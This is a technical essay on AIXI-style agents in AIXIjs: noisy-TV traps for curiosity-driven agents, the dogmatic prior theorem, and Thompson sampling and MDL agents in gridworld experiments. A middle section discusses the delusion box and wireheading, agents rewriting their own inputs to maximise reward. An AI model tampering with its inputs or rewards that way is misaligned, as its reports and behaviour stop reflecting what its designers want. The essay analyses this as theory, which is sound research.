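*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) addresses the noise problem with the Kullback-Leibler agent, which it defines for any countable class of stochastic environments. The paper shows that this agent does not count noise as information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI may never do. BayesExp later used the agent's information-seeking policy for its bursts of exploration.

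The 2013 paper includes various toy experiments with the Kullback-Leibler agent, so Aslanides and colleagues' later claim to have run the only experiments on AIXI's variants is too strong. Their experiments do compare many more agents.

### The "hooked on noise" demonstration

In this demonstration, Aslanides put a noise tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile gives no reward and produces observations drawn with equal probability from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring.

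The Square and Shannon agents stayed at the noise tile and stopped exploring. Their exploration curves are so similar that one hides the other on the graph. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignored the tile and explored the maze normally.

Aslanides built this maze to trap the entropy-seeking agents, so the result illustrates the mathematics more than it tests it. The trap works at a horizon of six steps, with a planner that samples only a few hundred possible futures, but the experiment does not show how often an agent would meet such a strong source of noise in a maze that was not designed to trap it.

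The Kullback-Leibler agent's indifference also depends on its candidates agreeing about the noise tile. An agent that didn't already know the tile was random would have a reason to look at it. Suppose it thought the tile was equally likely to show one fixed picture or to choose among 256 at random. It would expect to gain about 0.98 bits of information from its first look, and if a different picture appeared, it would have nothing more to learn from the tile. With more hypotheses, such as hidden patterns in the sequence of pictures, the agent would watch for longer.

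In the broadest model classes, a Kullback-Leibler agent never becomes completely certain. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation made before then can rule out. The agent still has less and less to gain from watching the same thing.

### Exploration in the ordinary maze

Aslanides also ran the three agents in the standard ten-by-ten maze, which has a dispenser but no noise tile. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 cycles, averaged over 50 runs, plus or minus one standard deviation.

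| Agent | $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ | $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 98.8 ± 0.93 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

All three agents explored more with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$, where they had to learn the layout, than with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, where they knew everything except the dispenser's location. This is mainly because the first reward under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ collapses an agent's posterior onto the true maze, which leaves it nothing more to learn.

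After the collapse, every action has a value of zero for the Kullback-Leibler agent. The program breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders aimlessly. The Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser, because its irregular payouts are the only thing left that they can't predict. Their exploration levels off after about 150 cycles. (The dispenser is also the only source of reward, and both agents collected more of it than AIξ did.)

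These different reactions explain at least part of the Kullback-Leibler agent's lead under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$. Its random walk sometimes reaches new tiles, while an agent that stays on the dispenser reaches none. The lead is therefore weak evidence of better exploration. It is also small compared with the variation between runs. But with 50 runs, the standard error of each average is about three to four points, so an 11-point difference is probably real. The 0.3-point difference between Square and Shannon is too small to be meaningful.

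The standard deviations are large because they depend on when the agent happens to find the dispenser. An agent that finds it early stops exploring with most of the maze unseen, while one that finds it late may already have visited every tile. This makes the percentage of tiles visited a poor measure of the Kullback-Leibler agent's success under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$. The agent may get a low score even if it learns everything within twenty cycles, which is ideal by its own standard.

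Under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$, where learning continues after the first payout, the Kullback-Leibler agent had explored over 90% of the maze on average after 100 cycles. In one run, it first reached the dispenser at cycle 72, then continued to the tiles it had not visited. Its speed probably depends on the maze and the settings, because in another run shown by Aslanides and colleagues, the agent was still exploring at cycle 440, with just over 90% of the maze discovered.

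The differences under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ are far too large to be due to chance in the payouts or the search. But all the runs used the same maze. AIXIjs also uses a substitute for the agent's entropy with this model class, so the score of 98.8% was obtained with an approximation of information gain.

The gap between Square and Shannon is harder to explain. They scored almost the same under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ but 14 points apart under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$, although both look for improbable percepts. Aslanides attributes this to β, an artificial cap on utility that the planner needs because the Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit.

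If β is too low, one rare percept can dominate the search. After 98 unrewarded visits to an empty tile, the model gives a payout there a probability of at most 1 in 100, so a simulated payout is worth at least 6.6 bits. With β set to 1 bit and a horizon of six steps, that percept adds 1.1 to an estimate that should never exceed 1. The search then keeps returning to the future in which the payout happened. The AIXIjs setting of 1,000 is more likely to cause the opposite problem, where the search spreads its simulations almost evenly over good and bad plans.

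$\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ makes it harder to choose β well, because the probability of a payout on an empty tile keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. But this can't be the whole explanation if β was also 1,000 under $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, where the Shannon agent did no worse than the Square agent. The posterior's collapse may have hidden the difference there by stopping both agents at the dispenser. Repeating the experiment with several values of β would test this.

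### Can an agent fake knowledge?

Part of the appeal of knowledge-seeking agents is the claim that they have no reason to tamper with their own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, and that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use it too. Of the agents they considered, they argued that only the knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use it.

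The argument concerns an early relative of the Square agent. This earlier agent tries to make its whole history as improbable as possible, and an improbable history rules out many environments. If the agent uses a delusion box to write its own observations, it can establish that it has the box, but it can't rule out any of the many environments that contain one. To narrow these down, it needs observations from the world behind the box, which it can't get while using the box.

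Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can't create new knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. He suggested that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, though he said he was not completely sure.

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper presents its conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", not proofs. The statement about knowledge-seeking covers an optimal agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect that an agent that has to learn the environment would behave similarly. They also model environments as deterministic programs.

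Randomness undermines the argument for the entropy-seeking agents. An agent that turns on a source of noise chooses when the noise appears but does not know what it will be. Square and Shannon agents value this noise as much as a discovery. Orseau accepted that fixation on a detuned television could be called "self-delusion". The Kullback-Leibler agent avoids this form of self-delusion because it gains nothing from noise that it recognises as noise.

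Orseau's suggestion that knowledge-seeking is unique has also met an objection. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. Such an agent would judge a plan to alter its inputs by what it cares about now, as a person might reject a drug for the sake of their health and relationships. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate one would have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

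If Hibbard is right, a designer can protect an agent from deluding itself and still give it a task. A pure knowledge-seeker, by contrast, only learns. In the maze, the Kullback-Leibler agent walks away from a dispenser worth about 75 points per cycle to look at unvisited tiles. This may suit an explorer, but it does not solve the problem of getting an agent to do what its designer wants.

Orseau and colleagues show that the Kullback-Leibler agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that an agent whose only goal was to predict its future might jump into a trap where every observation was the same, since its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do this, because the trap would leave it nothing to learn. But an agent can only avoid a trap if its beliefs give it some reason to expect one.

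### The noisy television in later systems

Later researchers who trained neural networks to explore ran into the same problem. When a task rarely gives a reward, an agent that moves at random may never find one. Designers therefore often add a curiosity bonus, such as a reward for observations that the agent's network predicted badly. Static on a television never becomes predictable, so an agent can keep earning the bonus by watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) traces the issue to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991 and describes robust exploration despite such distractions as an open problem.

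Neural networks with a prediction-error bonus get stuck for a slightly different reason from the Shannon agent. The Shannon agent in AIXIjs can model the noise perfectly and still value it, while the bonus keeps rewarding the network for static as if it could still be learned. In both cases, the utility includes randomness that learning cannot remove.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect in a grid with a noisy television in one room. It tested PPO+RND, which combines a standard training algorithm with a novelty bonus, and SGCRL, which is trained to reach a goal. PPO+RND spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as SGCRL, and the difference persisted after it had found the goal. PPO+RND visited 91% of the 371 possible states, many of which differed only in what the television showed, compared with 36% for SGCRL.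 But its success rate fell by only about 11%, against 8% for SGCRL. Unlike the tile in AIXIjs, which stops an agent completely, the television took up much of PPO+RND's time but did not stop it.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found a more severe effect. An agent rewarded for its raw prediction error failed completely when there was noise. The novelty bonus used in PPO+RND failed in the same way when it took the television's pixels as input.

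An obvious remedy is to reward improvement in prediction rather than prediction error, which is close to what the Kullback-Leibler agent does. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a method of this kind, on the grounds that an agent makes no progress on something it can't learn. But progress is hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* also tested an early version of this approach that estimates improvement from single samples. Chance differences between samples gave the agent false rewards in noisy areas, and it could do worse than an agent that moved at random. With $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, the Kullback-Leibler agent avoids this problem because, unlike a neural network, it has a complete list of candidate environments and can calculate exactly how each percept changes its beliefs.

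Random rewards can also distract an agent. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) introduces an agent that looks for places where its estimates of future reward are wrong. It doesn't seek novel observations, so a television shouldn't affect it directly. But the paper acknowledges that the agent might get stuck where rewards are random, because they would keep differing from its estimates even after it had learned the average. The Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser in the AIXIjs maze for a similar reason.

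Researchers were still using the noisy television as a test in May 2026. *CIG* (2026) adds versions of it to a set of grid mazes, a maze for a simulated ant-like robot and a three-by-three puzzle. The agent can use an action to replace part of the image with new random content. In the robot's maze, for instance, it can change the colours of the walls any number of times without moving. It controls when the colours change but not which ones appear, and *CIG* describes this as the kind of setting that traps agents driven by prediction error. The task, the available actions and the time allowed are the same as in the original versions, so comparing the two shows how much exploration the agent loses to the noise.

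## The Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior

The Bayes-optimal agent, AIξ, explores only when it expects to earn more reward by doing so, unlike the Kullback-Leibler agent. With some priors, AIξ never explores.

### Why exploration stops

In 2010 Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero. The proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau extended the result to any fixed prior over the computable environments.

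Suppose an agent has two levers. The left lever gives half a point per pull. The right lever gives nothing until some unknown step, then one point per pull from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the right lever never giving points, 1/4 to it starting at step 1, 1/8 to it starting at step 2, and so on. It discounts at 0.99 per step, so one point at every step from now on is worth 100 in total. Pulling the right lever gains the agent 50 points if the lever has started giving points, and loses it half a point otherwise. The pull is worthwhile only if the probability that the lever has started giving points is above about 1%.

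Each failed pull of the right lever rules out every starting date up to that step. After seven failures in the first seven steps, the probability that the lever will ever pay is 1/129, or just under 0.8%, and the agent never pulls it again. Pulling the left lever provides no evidence about the right one, so the agent never revises this estimate upward. If the right lever starts paying at step 8, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on.

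A different prior would only change when the agent stops pulling. The probabilities of all the starting dates add up to at most one, so after enough failures, the probability left for later dates is too small to justify another pull. Stopping is the correct choice given the agent's beliefs, because it has the highest expected reward.

In the lever example, the agent still earns half of the best possible reward. Orseau's theorem does not establish how much worse an agent can do.

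### The dogmatic prior theorem

AIXI cannot succeed in every computable environment, but it might succeed in simpler families, such as slot machines or sequence prediction. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that whether it does depends on the prior, and that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Their setting has rewards between 0 and 1, and they rescale values to the same range. "Hell" is a state in which the reward is 0 forever. A universal mixture is one that gives some positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class. The theorem starts from any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any number $\varepsilon>0$. It states that there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ with the following property. After every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and satisfies

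$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon,$$

the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal action for an agent that plans with $\xi'$.

The proof builds $\xi'$ around an environment $\nu$ that punishes disobedience. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ gives every percept the same probability as $\xi$ does. The first action that departs from $\pi$ sends the agent to hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

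It is still universal, because the part that comes from $\xi$ gives every environment some weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, its experience cannot count against $\nu$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their shares of the agent's belief at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$, however long the history grows. Continuing with $\pi$ has the same value under both, and by assumption this value is above $\varepsilon$. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its overall value is at most

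$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from disobeying. It will therefore keep following a prescribed policy worth only 0.02, even if another policy would earn close to 1.

The condition on $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ matters because an agent that expects little reward from following $\pi$ has little to lose by deviating. If it expects $\varepsilon$ or less, the theorem no longer applies and the agent may deviate. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes the agent follow $\pi$ like an ideology, whatever $\pi$ is.

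This proof requires the mixture $\xi$ to belong to the agent's own model class, because $\nu$ copies $\xi$'s predictions. Leike removed that requirement in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. In his version, every environment has a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and sends the agent to hell if it deviates. The prior gives each twin far more weight than the original.

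### How badly AIXI can do

AIXI can therefore be made to imitate any computable policy. For every such policy and every margin, some universal prior brings AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but its prior makes it dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. Its average reward is 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random. In a slot-machine problem, a dogmatic agent can get stuck on any arm with a positive expected payout.

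The theorem also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure uses a different prior, a policy that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

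A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this weaker standard, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy does, so it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. If another policy does better in some environment, the class also contains an environment that reproduces a history up to the point where the two policies choose different actions, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever and the other policy 0.

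There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward can succeed at sequence prediction under any universal prior, because the possible loss of later rewards does not affect its choices. The Bayes-optimal agent is also strongly asymptotically optimal if its class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, where mistakes are reversible, and its effective horizon grows without limit. As the horizon grows, the agent can justify more exploration. This result does not cover the agents in AIXIjs, because their constant discount factor of 0.99 fixes the effective horizon.

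### Why a passive predictor recovers

A program that only predicts a sequence may start with an equally bad prior, but it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it keeps getting evidence. If a predictor is 99% sure of a false hypothesis, and each observation is twice as likely under the true one, seven observations make the true one more probable. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a billion, it takes 30 observations.

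The choice of universal prior matters less in Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI extends to action, than in AIXI. The limit on Solomonoff induction's errors, like the limit on AIXI's prediction errors, grows with the length of the shortest program for the data. That length depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. Switching machines adds at most a constant to the length, because a program for one machine can run on another with a translator in front of it. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee for its actions.

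An agent chooses what evidence it receives through its actions. The dogmatic agent could refute its belief in hell with a single disobedient action, but the belief makes that action look worse than obeying. Its estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value, so its experience may never suggest that anything is wrong. Testing how well the agent predicts its own experience would not reveal the problem.

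### The demonstration in AIXIjs

In Aslanides's small version of this situation, AIξ starts in the corner of an ordinary gridworld with no traps, but its prior gives a high probability (99% in the browser version) to the neighbouring tiles being traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, compared with 1 point per step while waiting in the corner.

The agent stays in the corner for the whole simulation. It cannot see a trap from the next tile, so every hypothesis about the neighbouring tiles predicts the same percepts while it stands still, and the agent's belief about them does not change.

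Over a standard run of 200 cycles, the agent would score −200, or −1 per cycle, while an agent that stood on the usual dispenser would average almost 75 points per cycle. Aslanides describes the result as almost as bad as possible, since walking into walls would be worse. He left out the graph because he thought it would be boring, so the thesis describes the behaviour but gives no data. Aslanides and colleagues mention the danger of bad priors but report no experiment with one.

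Aslanides does not say how strong the belief has to be, but a simple calculation, which is not his, gives an idea. It uses the standard planning horizon of six steps and ignores discounting, which changes little over so short a time. Waiting costs the agent 6 points, and falling into a trap costs it 30. Let $V$ be the total it expects from moving if there is no trap, and $p$ the probability it gives to a trap. It stays if

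$$(1-p)V-30p<-6,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{V+6}{V+30}.$$

| Prospects within six steps if there is no trap | $V$ | Agent stays if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Only empty tiles | −6 | 0 |
| Six new tiles, with one dispenser hidden among 60 | about 16 | about 0.48 |
| A known dispenser three moves away | about 298 | about 0.93 |
| 100 points at every step | 600 | about 0.96 |

The figure of 298 comes from two moves over empty tiles and four cycles on a dispenser that gives an average reward of 75 per cycle. Near the break-even point, randomness in the planner's sampling would also affect the choice.

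The top row shows that a short horizon can keep the agent still without any dogmatism. If the agent expects only empty tiles within six steps, it gains nothing by moving, so even a tiny probability of a trap is enough to make it stay put. An agent that planned further ahead might take the risk to reach a distant dispenser. Someone watching the agent sit in its corner therefore couldn't tell whether its prior or its planner was responsible.

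An agent that is 99% sure of a trap stays put however far ahead it plans. If it expects an average of $a$ points per step from moving safely, moving and staying put have equal expected value when the probability of a trap is $(a+1)/(a+5)$, whatever the horizon. Since $a$ cannot exceed 100, this probability cannot exceed 101/105, or about 0.96.

### What the demonstration shares with the theorem

On the theorem's scale, where the worst reward is 0 and the best is 1, a trap that deducts 5 points per step is hell, with a reward of 0. Waiting is worth 4/105, or about 0.038. An agent that is 99% sure of a trap expects at most 0.01 from moving, so it stays. Like the agent in the proof, it follows the favoured policy, though poor, because it expects even less from leaving it.

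The theorem's condition also suggests an experiment that Aslanides does not report, which is to raise the penalty for waiting gradually from 1 point per step to 5, the same as for a trap. At 5 points the agent would have nothing to lose by moving, so it should leave the corner at some point during the increase, even if it remains 99% sure of a trap. With the prospects in the second row of the table, it would leave at a penalty of about 4.9.

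The demonstration is much weaker than the theorem in one respect, because its prior covers only a short list of mazes. Aslanides wrote the list by hand and gave most of the weight to mazes with traps next to the agent, so it is not surprising that the prior is bad. The theorem is more surprising because it concerns universal mixtures, which include every computable environment. Researchers might have hoped that such a broad class would protect the agent from a bad starting point, as it does in prediction, but the gridworld does not test this.

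The demonstration also covers only one policy, standing still, while the theorem covers every computable policy. A dogmatic agent could instead walk a loop past a poor dispenser and never try the better one next to it. Because this agent looks busy, an observer would find the problem harder to notice than in an agent that never moves.

### Can a better prior solve the problem?

A dogmatic prior seems an unlikely choice, because AIXI's prior is supposed to favour simple environments and a world that punishes every departure from one arbitrary policy seems contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural.

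In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find out which universal machines are natural without having to choose a starting point. He considered how likely one machine is to simulate another, with shorter translators making a simulation more likely. He then looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights on the machines that this process would leave unchanged. The weights would have shown which machines were natural, but no such distribution exists.

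Another proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines with short translators to and from it. This would exclude another bad prior in the same paper, the indifference prior, which applies to an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. It comes from a machine that uses $m$ extra bits at the start of each program to scramble the agent's actions. When the agent averages over all possible scramblings, its actions make no difference to what it expects, so every policy is optimal. The translator for this machine takes up to $m$ bits, which is long for an agent that cares about many steps.

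A limit on translator length works less well against dogmatic priors. Under Leike and Hutter's bounds, the machine for a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends on how complex the favoured policy and $\varepsilon$ are, so a simple policy such as "always stand still" adds very little. The proposal also requires someone to choose the reference machine, which is the original problem.

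A better reason to call the dogmatic prior unnatural is that it gives far more weight to environments that punish departures from $\pi$ than to ones that reward them. An environment that gives reward 1 forever after the first departure has almost the same program as one that gives reward 0 forever. A prior based on program length would normally give the two similar weights, so their effects would roughly cancel out. A reasonable simplicity prior is therefore unlikely to paralyse an agent from its first step.

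But Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior, including a balanced one. A better prior may get the agent out of its corner, but it cannot keep the agent exploring for as long as some environments require. No prior can protect AIXI in every environment either, because whatever its first action is, the class contains an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since which agents count as intelligent depends on the choice of machine.

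Later work has mostly taken the result as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends universal agents to settings with several learners, uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of how a bad prior can stop AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour. It also credits AIXI with Pareto optimality, without noting in that discussion that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments. It suggests fixing the problem by adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, instead of choosing a better prior. Kim and Lee's AIQI (2026) also adds exploration, by acting at random with a small fixed probability.

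Leike and Hutter also recommend adding exploration, but they warn that it can force an agent to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful. In Aslanides's demonstration, one forced step would have freed the agent because the traps were imaginary, but it would have trapped the agent permanently if they had been real.

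## Agents that act on one hypothesis at a time: Thompson sampling and MDL

AIξ averages over every environment it considers possible, so a single hypothesis that predicts disaster if it moves can, given enough weight, keep it from ever moving. AIXIjs includes two agents that instead act as if one hypothesis were true and switch to another later. The Thompson sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight. The MDL (minimum description length) agent picks the simplest hypothesis that its history has not ruled out.

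### How Thompson sampling works

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for slot-machine problems, where an agent chooses between options with unknown payouts. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments. Their agent repeats these steps:

1. It draws one environment $\rho$ from the model class, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. It works out the policy that would be optimal if $\rho$ were the true environment.
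3. It follows that policy for one effective horizon, which leaves out only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight. After every percept, it updates all the weights by Bayes' rule.
4. It draws again, using a smaller $\varepsilon$ as time goes on.

In 2016 Leike and colleagues proved that this agent, with policy $\pi_T$, is asymptotically optimal in mean. For every environment $\mu$ in a countable class,

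$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_{\mu}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h)-V^{\pi_T}_{\mu}(h)\right]\to 0$$

as the history $h$ grows. The environment may be partially observable and may contain traps.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the intuition by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Some lead to a policy that is nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent acts on one of these, it earns less than predicted and lowers that environment's weight. The rest predict too little reward, and acting on them may never reveal the mistake. But whenever the agent draws an environment from the first group, it earns more than the pessimistic ones predicted, so it lowers their weight too.

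The agent loses some reward by committing to one hypothesis at a time. Leike and colleagues describe a world where a safe action earns half a point per step, and a two-step detour earns nothing but might start to give a reward at some unknown later time. The agent has to keep trying the detour forever, in case the reward has appeared. If it has not, an informed agent that had taken the first step would turn back at once, but Thompson sampling takes the second step because that step is optimal under the hypothesis it drew. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses at least 0.005 by doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is small, but it recurs forever and never shrinks, so Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

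In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean but left open whether it is weakly optimal. A year later, Aslanides and colleagues cited that paper when they described Thompson sampling as weakly optimal.

### Thompson sampling in the maze

AIXIjs runs Thompson sampling with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, the list of mazes that differ only in where the dispenser is, so each draw amounts to picking a tile. The agent commits to each draw for one planning horizon. It walks to the tile, waits there for the remaining time, and draws again.

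Aslanides ran the agent 50 times in the standard maze, and no run found the dispenser before cycle 50. The chance of finding it that early is therefore probably below 6%, at least in this maze. AIξ needed far fewer cycles to start earning reward.

One cause is that the agent stays too long on the tile it has sampled. Aslanides points out that with θ = 0.75, four cycles without a reward are enough to be more than 99% sure that a tile is not the dispenser. That figure applies to an agent that starts at 50%. In a maze with 60 candidate tiles, each tile starts with a weight of 1/60, and one cycle without a reward lowers it to about 0.4%. Further cycles on the tile are then nearly wasted, and AIξ would already be moving to another one.

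The other cause is the planner's limited horizon. If the agent samples a dispenser location more than one planning horizon away, no plan it can simulate reaches it. All plans that avoid walls then look equally bad, and the agent has no reason to head toward the sampled location. AIξ has this problem less often because it gives weight to every tile it has not visited, so there is often a possible dispenser nearby.

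A longer horizon fixes the planning problem but makes the agent wait longer on each tile. The table shows this trade-off for an open ten-by-ten grid where the agent starts in a corner. Walls would make many of the routes longer.

| Planning horizon | Tiles within reach of the planner | Full commitments in 200 cycles | Cycles spent on a tile three moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 33 | 4 |
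| 12 | 79% | 16 | 10 |
| 18 | 100% | 11 | 16 |

Aslanides knew of no good compromise and concluded that he had accidentally built an ideal maze for making Thompson sampling perform badly. But the conflict arises partly because the software uses a single number to set both how far ahead the agent plans and how long it commits to a hypothesis. An agent could plan 18 steps ahead and still draw a new hypothesis after one empty cycle on its chosen tile. Aslanides reports no such run, and the optimality proof assumes the longer commitment.

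Following the theory exactly would make the agent even slower. With an effective horizon of 299 cycles, it would spend an entire 200-cycle run acting on its first draw. With 60 candidates, it would need about 30 draws on average to pick the right tile, or roughly 9,000 cycles. It would probably find the dispenser sooner by walking over it on the way to another tile, but the theorem doesn't require this.

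Better planning would not remove the disadvantage either. Leike and colleagues give an example with no planning difficulty, a slot machine with $n+1$ arms. Arm 1 always pays slightly less than one point, one unknown arm pays exactly one point, and the rest pay nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever, since the small improvement is not worth a search. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm because every hypothesis it can draw recommends one of the unknown arms. With $n$ = 100 and a payout of 0.995 on arm 1, the Bayes-optimal agent falls half a point short of the maximum over 100 pulls, while Thompson sampling falls about 50 points short. This assumes one pull per arm, and an agent that committed to each arm for longer would lose more.

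Thompson sampling has a practical advantage over AIξ because its planning takes less computation. Aslanides and colleagues first gave both agents the standard six-step horizon and 600 simulations per decision. Thompson sampling earned little on average, and its results varied widely between runs. With a ten-step horizon and 100 milliseconds per decision for both agents, AIξ still did better, but the gap was smaller. Since the horizon and the computing budget changed together, the comparison does not show which change narrowed the gap.

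*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later tested Inq, an exploring agent, in similar gridworlds, with Thompson sampling as a baseline.

### Comparison with Q-learning

Aslanides also compared Thompson sampling with Q-learning, a standard method that has no model of the environment. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated future reward for each combination of situation and action, and updates the relevant entry after each step. The Q-learning agent usually took the action with the highest estimate but acted at random 5% of the time (ε-greedy exploration). Every estimate started at 100, which encouraged the agent to try actions it had not yet taken.

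Q-learning rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 cycles. If it never bumped into a wall, it averaged fewer than two payouts per run. An agent that stood on the dispenser the whole time would collect about 150 payouts. Thompson sampling started slowly but did clearly better than Q-learning.

Aslanides concludes that random exploration without a model does not work in this maze. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the exploration method. The Thompson sampling agent starts with a map, and its model specifies that there is exactly one dispenser and how often it gives a reward. The Q-learning agent starts with none of this information and observes only which neighbouring tiles are walls, so a reward on one tile raises its value estimate for every tile with the same surroundings. Its exploration also wasn't purely random,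 because its value estimates started high.

### How the MDL agent works

The MDL agent in Aslanides's thesis needs a list of environments in order of complexity, and it follows a simple procedure:

1. It selects the simplest environment that still has a weight above zero.
2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment and updates the weights after each percept.
3. If a percept had zero probability in the selected environment, it drops that environment and returns to step 1.

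The idea comes from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which proves that a similar agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. In a deterministic environment, a wrong prediction rules out a hypothesis for good, so the agent only moves down its list. It can never move past the true environment, which always predicts correctly, so it must settle on one hypothesis after finitely many changes.

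An agent that follows the simplest hypothesis may settle on a wrong one. If that hypothesis is that the left lever gives half a point and the right lever gives nothing, the agent pulls the left lever forever and never discovers that the right one gives more. Lattimore and Hutter's agent avoids this with bursts of random actions. At step $n$ it starts a burst with probability $1/n$, and the burst lasts about $\log n$ steps. Over 200 steps there are about six bursts, none longer than about six steps. They note that the agent would not be optimal without the bursts.

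The MDL agent in AIXIjs has no bursts. This does little harm with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, because acting on a hypothesis also tests it. The agent goes to the tile where its hypothesis places the dispenser and observes whether it receives a reward.

### One dispenser that always pays and one that sometimes does

The hypotheses in $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ are all about equally complex, since they differ only in the position of one tile. Aslanides therefore used closeness to the agent's starting position, the top left corner, as a substitute for simplicity, and ordered the hypotheses row by row from there.

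He first used the standard dispenser, with θ = 0.75. The simplest hypothesis puts the dispenser on the agent's starting tile, so the agent stayed there and waited for the whole simulation. If the hypothesis were true, the probability of $t$ cycles in a row without a reward would be $0.25^t$:

| Unrewarded cycles | Probability if the dispenser were there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.004 |
| 20 | about $10^{-12}$ |
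| 200 | about $10^{-120}$ |

After 200 cycles the hypothesis is extremely improbable, but the MDL agent keeps acting on it because it checks only whether the probability is above zero. With the same evidence and update rule, AIξ would leave after a cycle or two because it compares the hypothesis with the alternatives.

Aslanides mentions that the agent would eventually move on because of rounding. JavaScript cannot represent positive numbers below about $5\times10^{-324}$. With 60 candidates, the first tile's weight would fall below this limit and round to zero after about 535 cycles. The agent would then go to the next tile and could wait about as long there.

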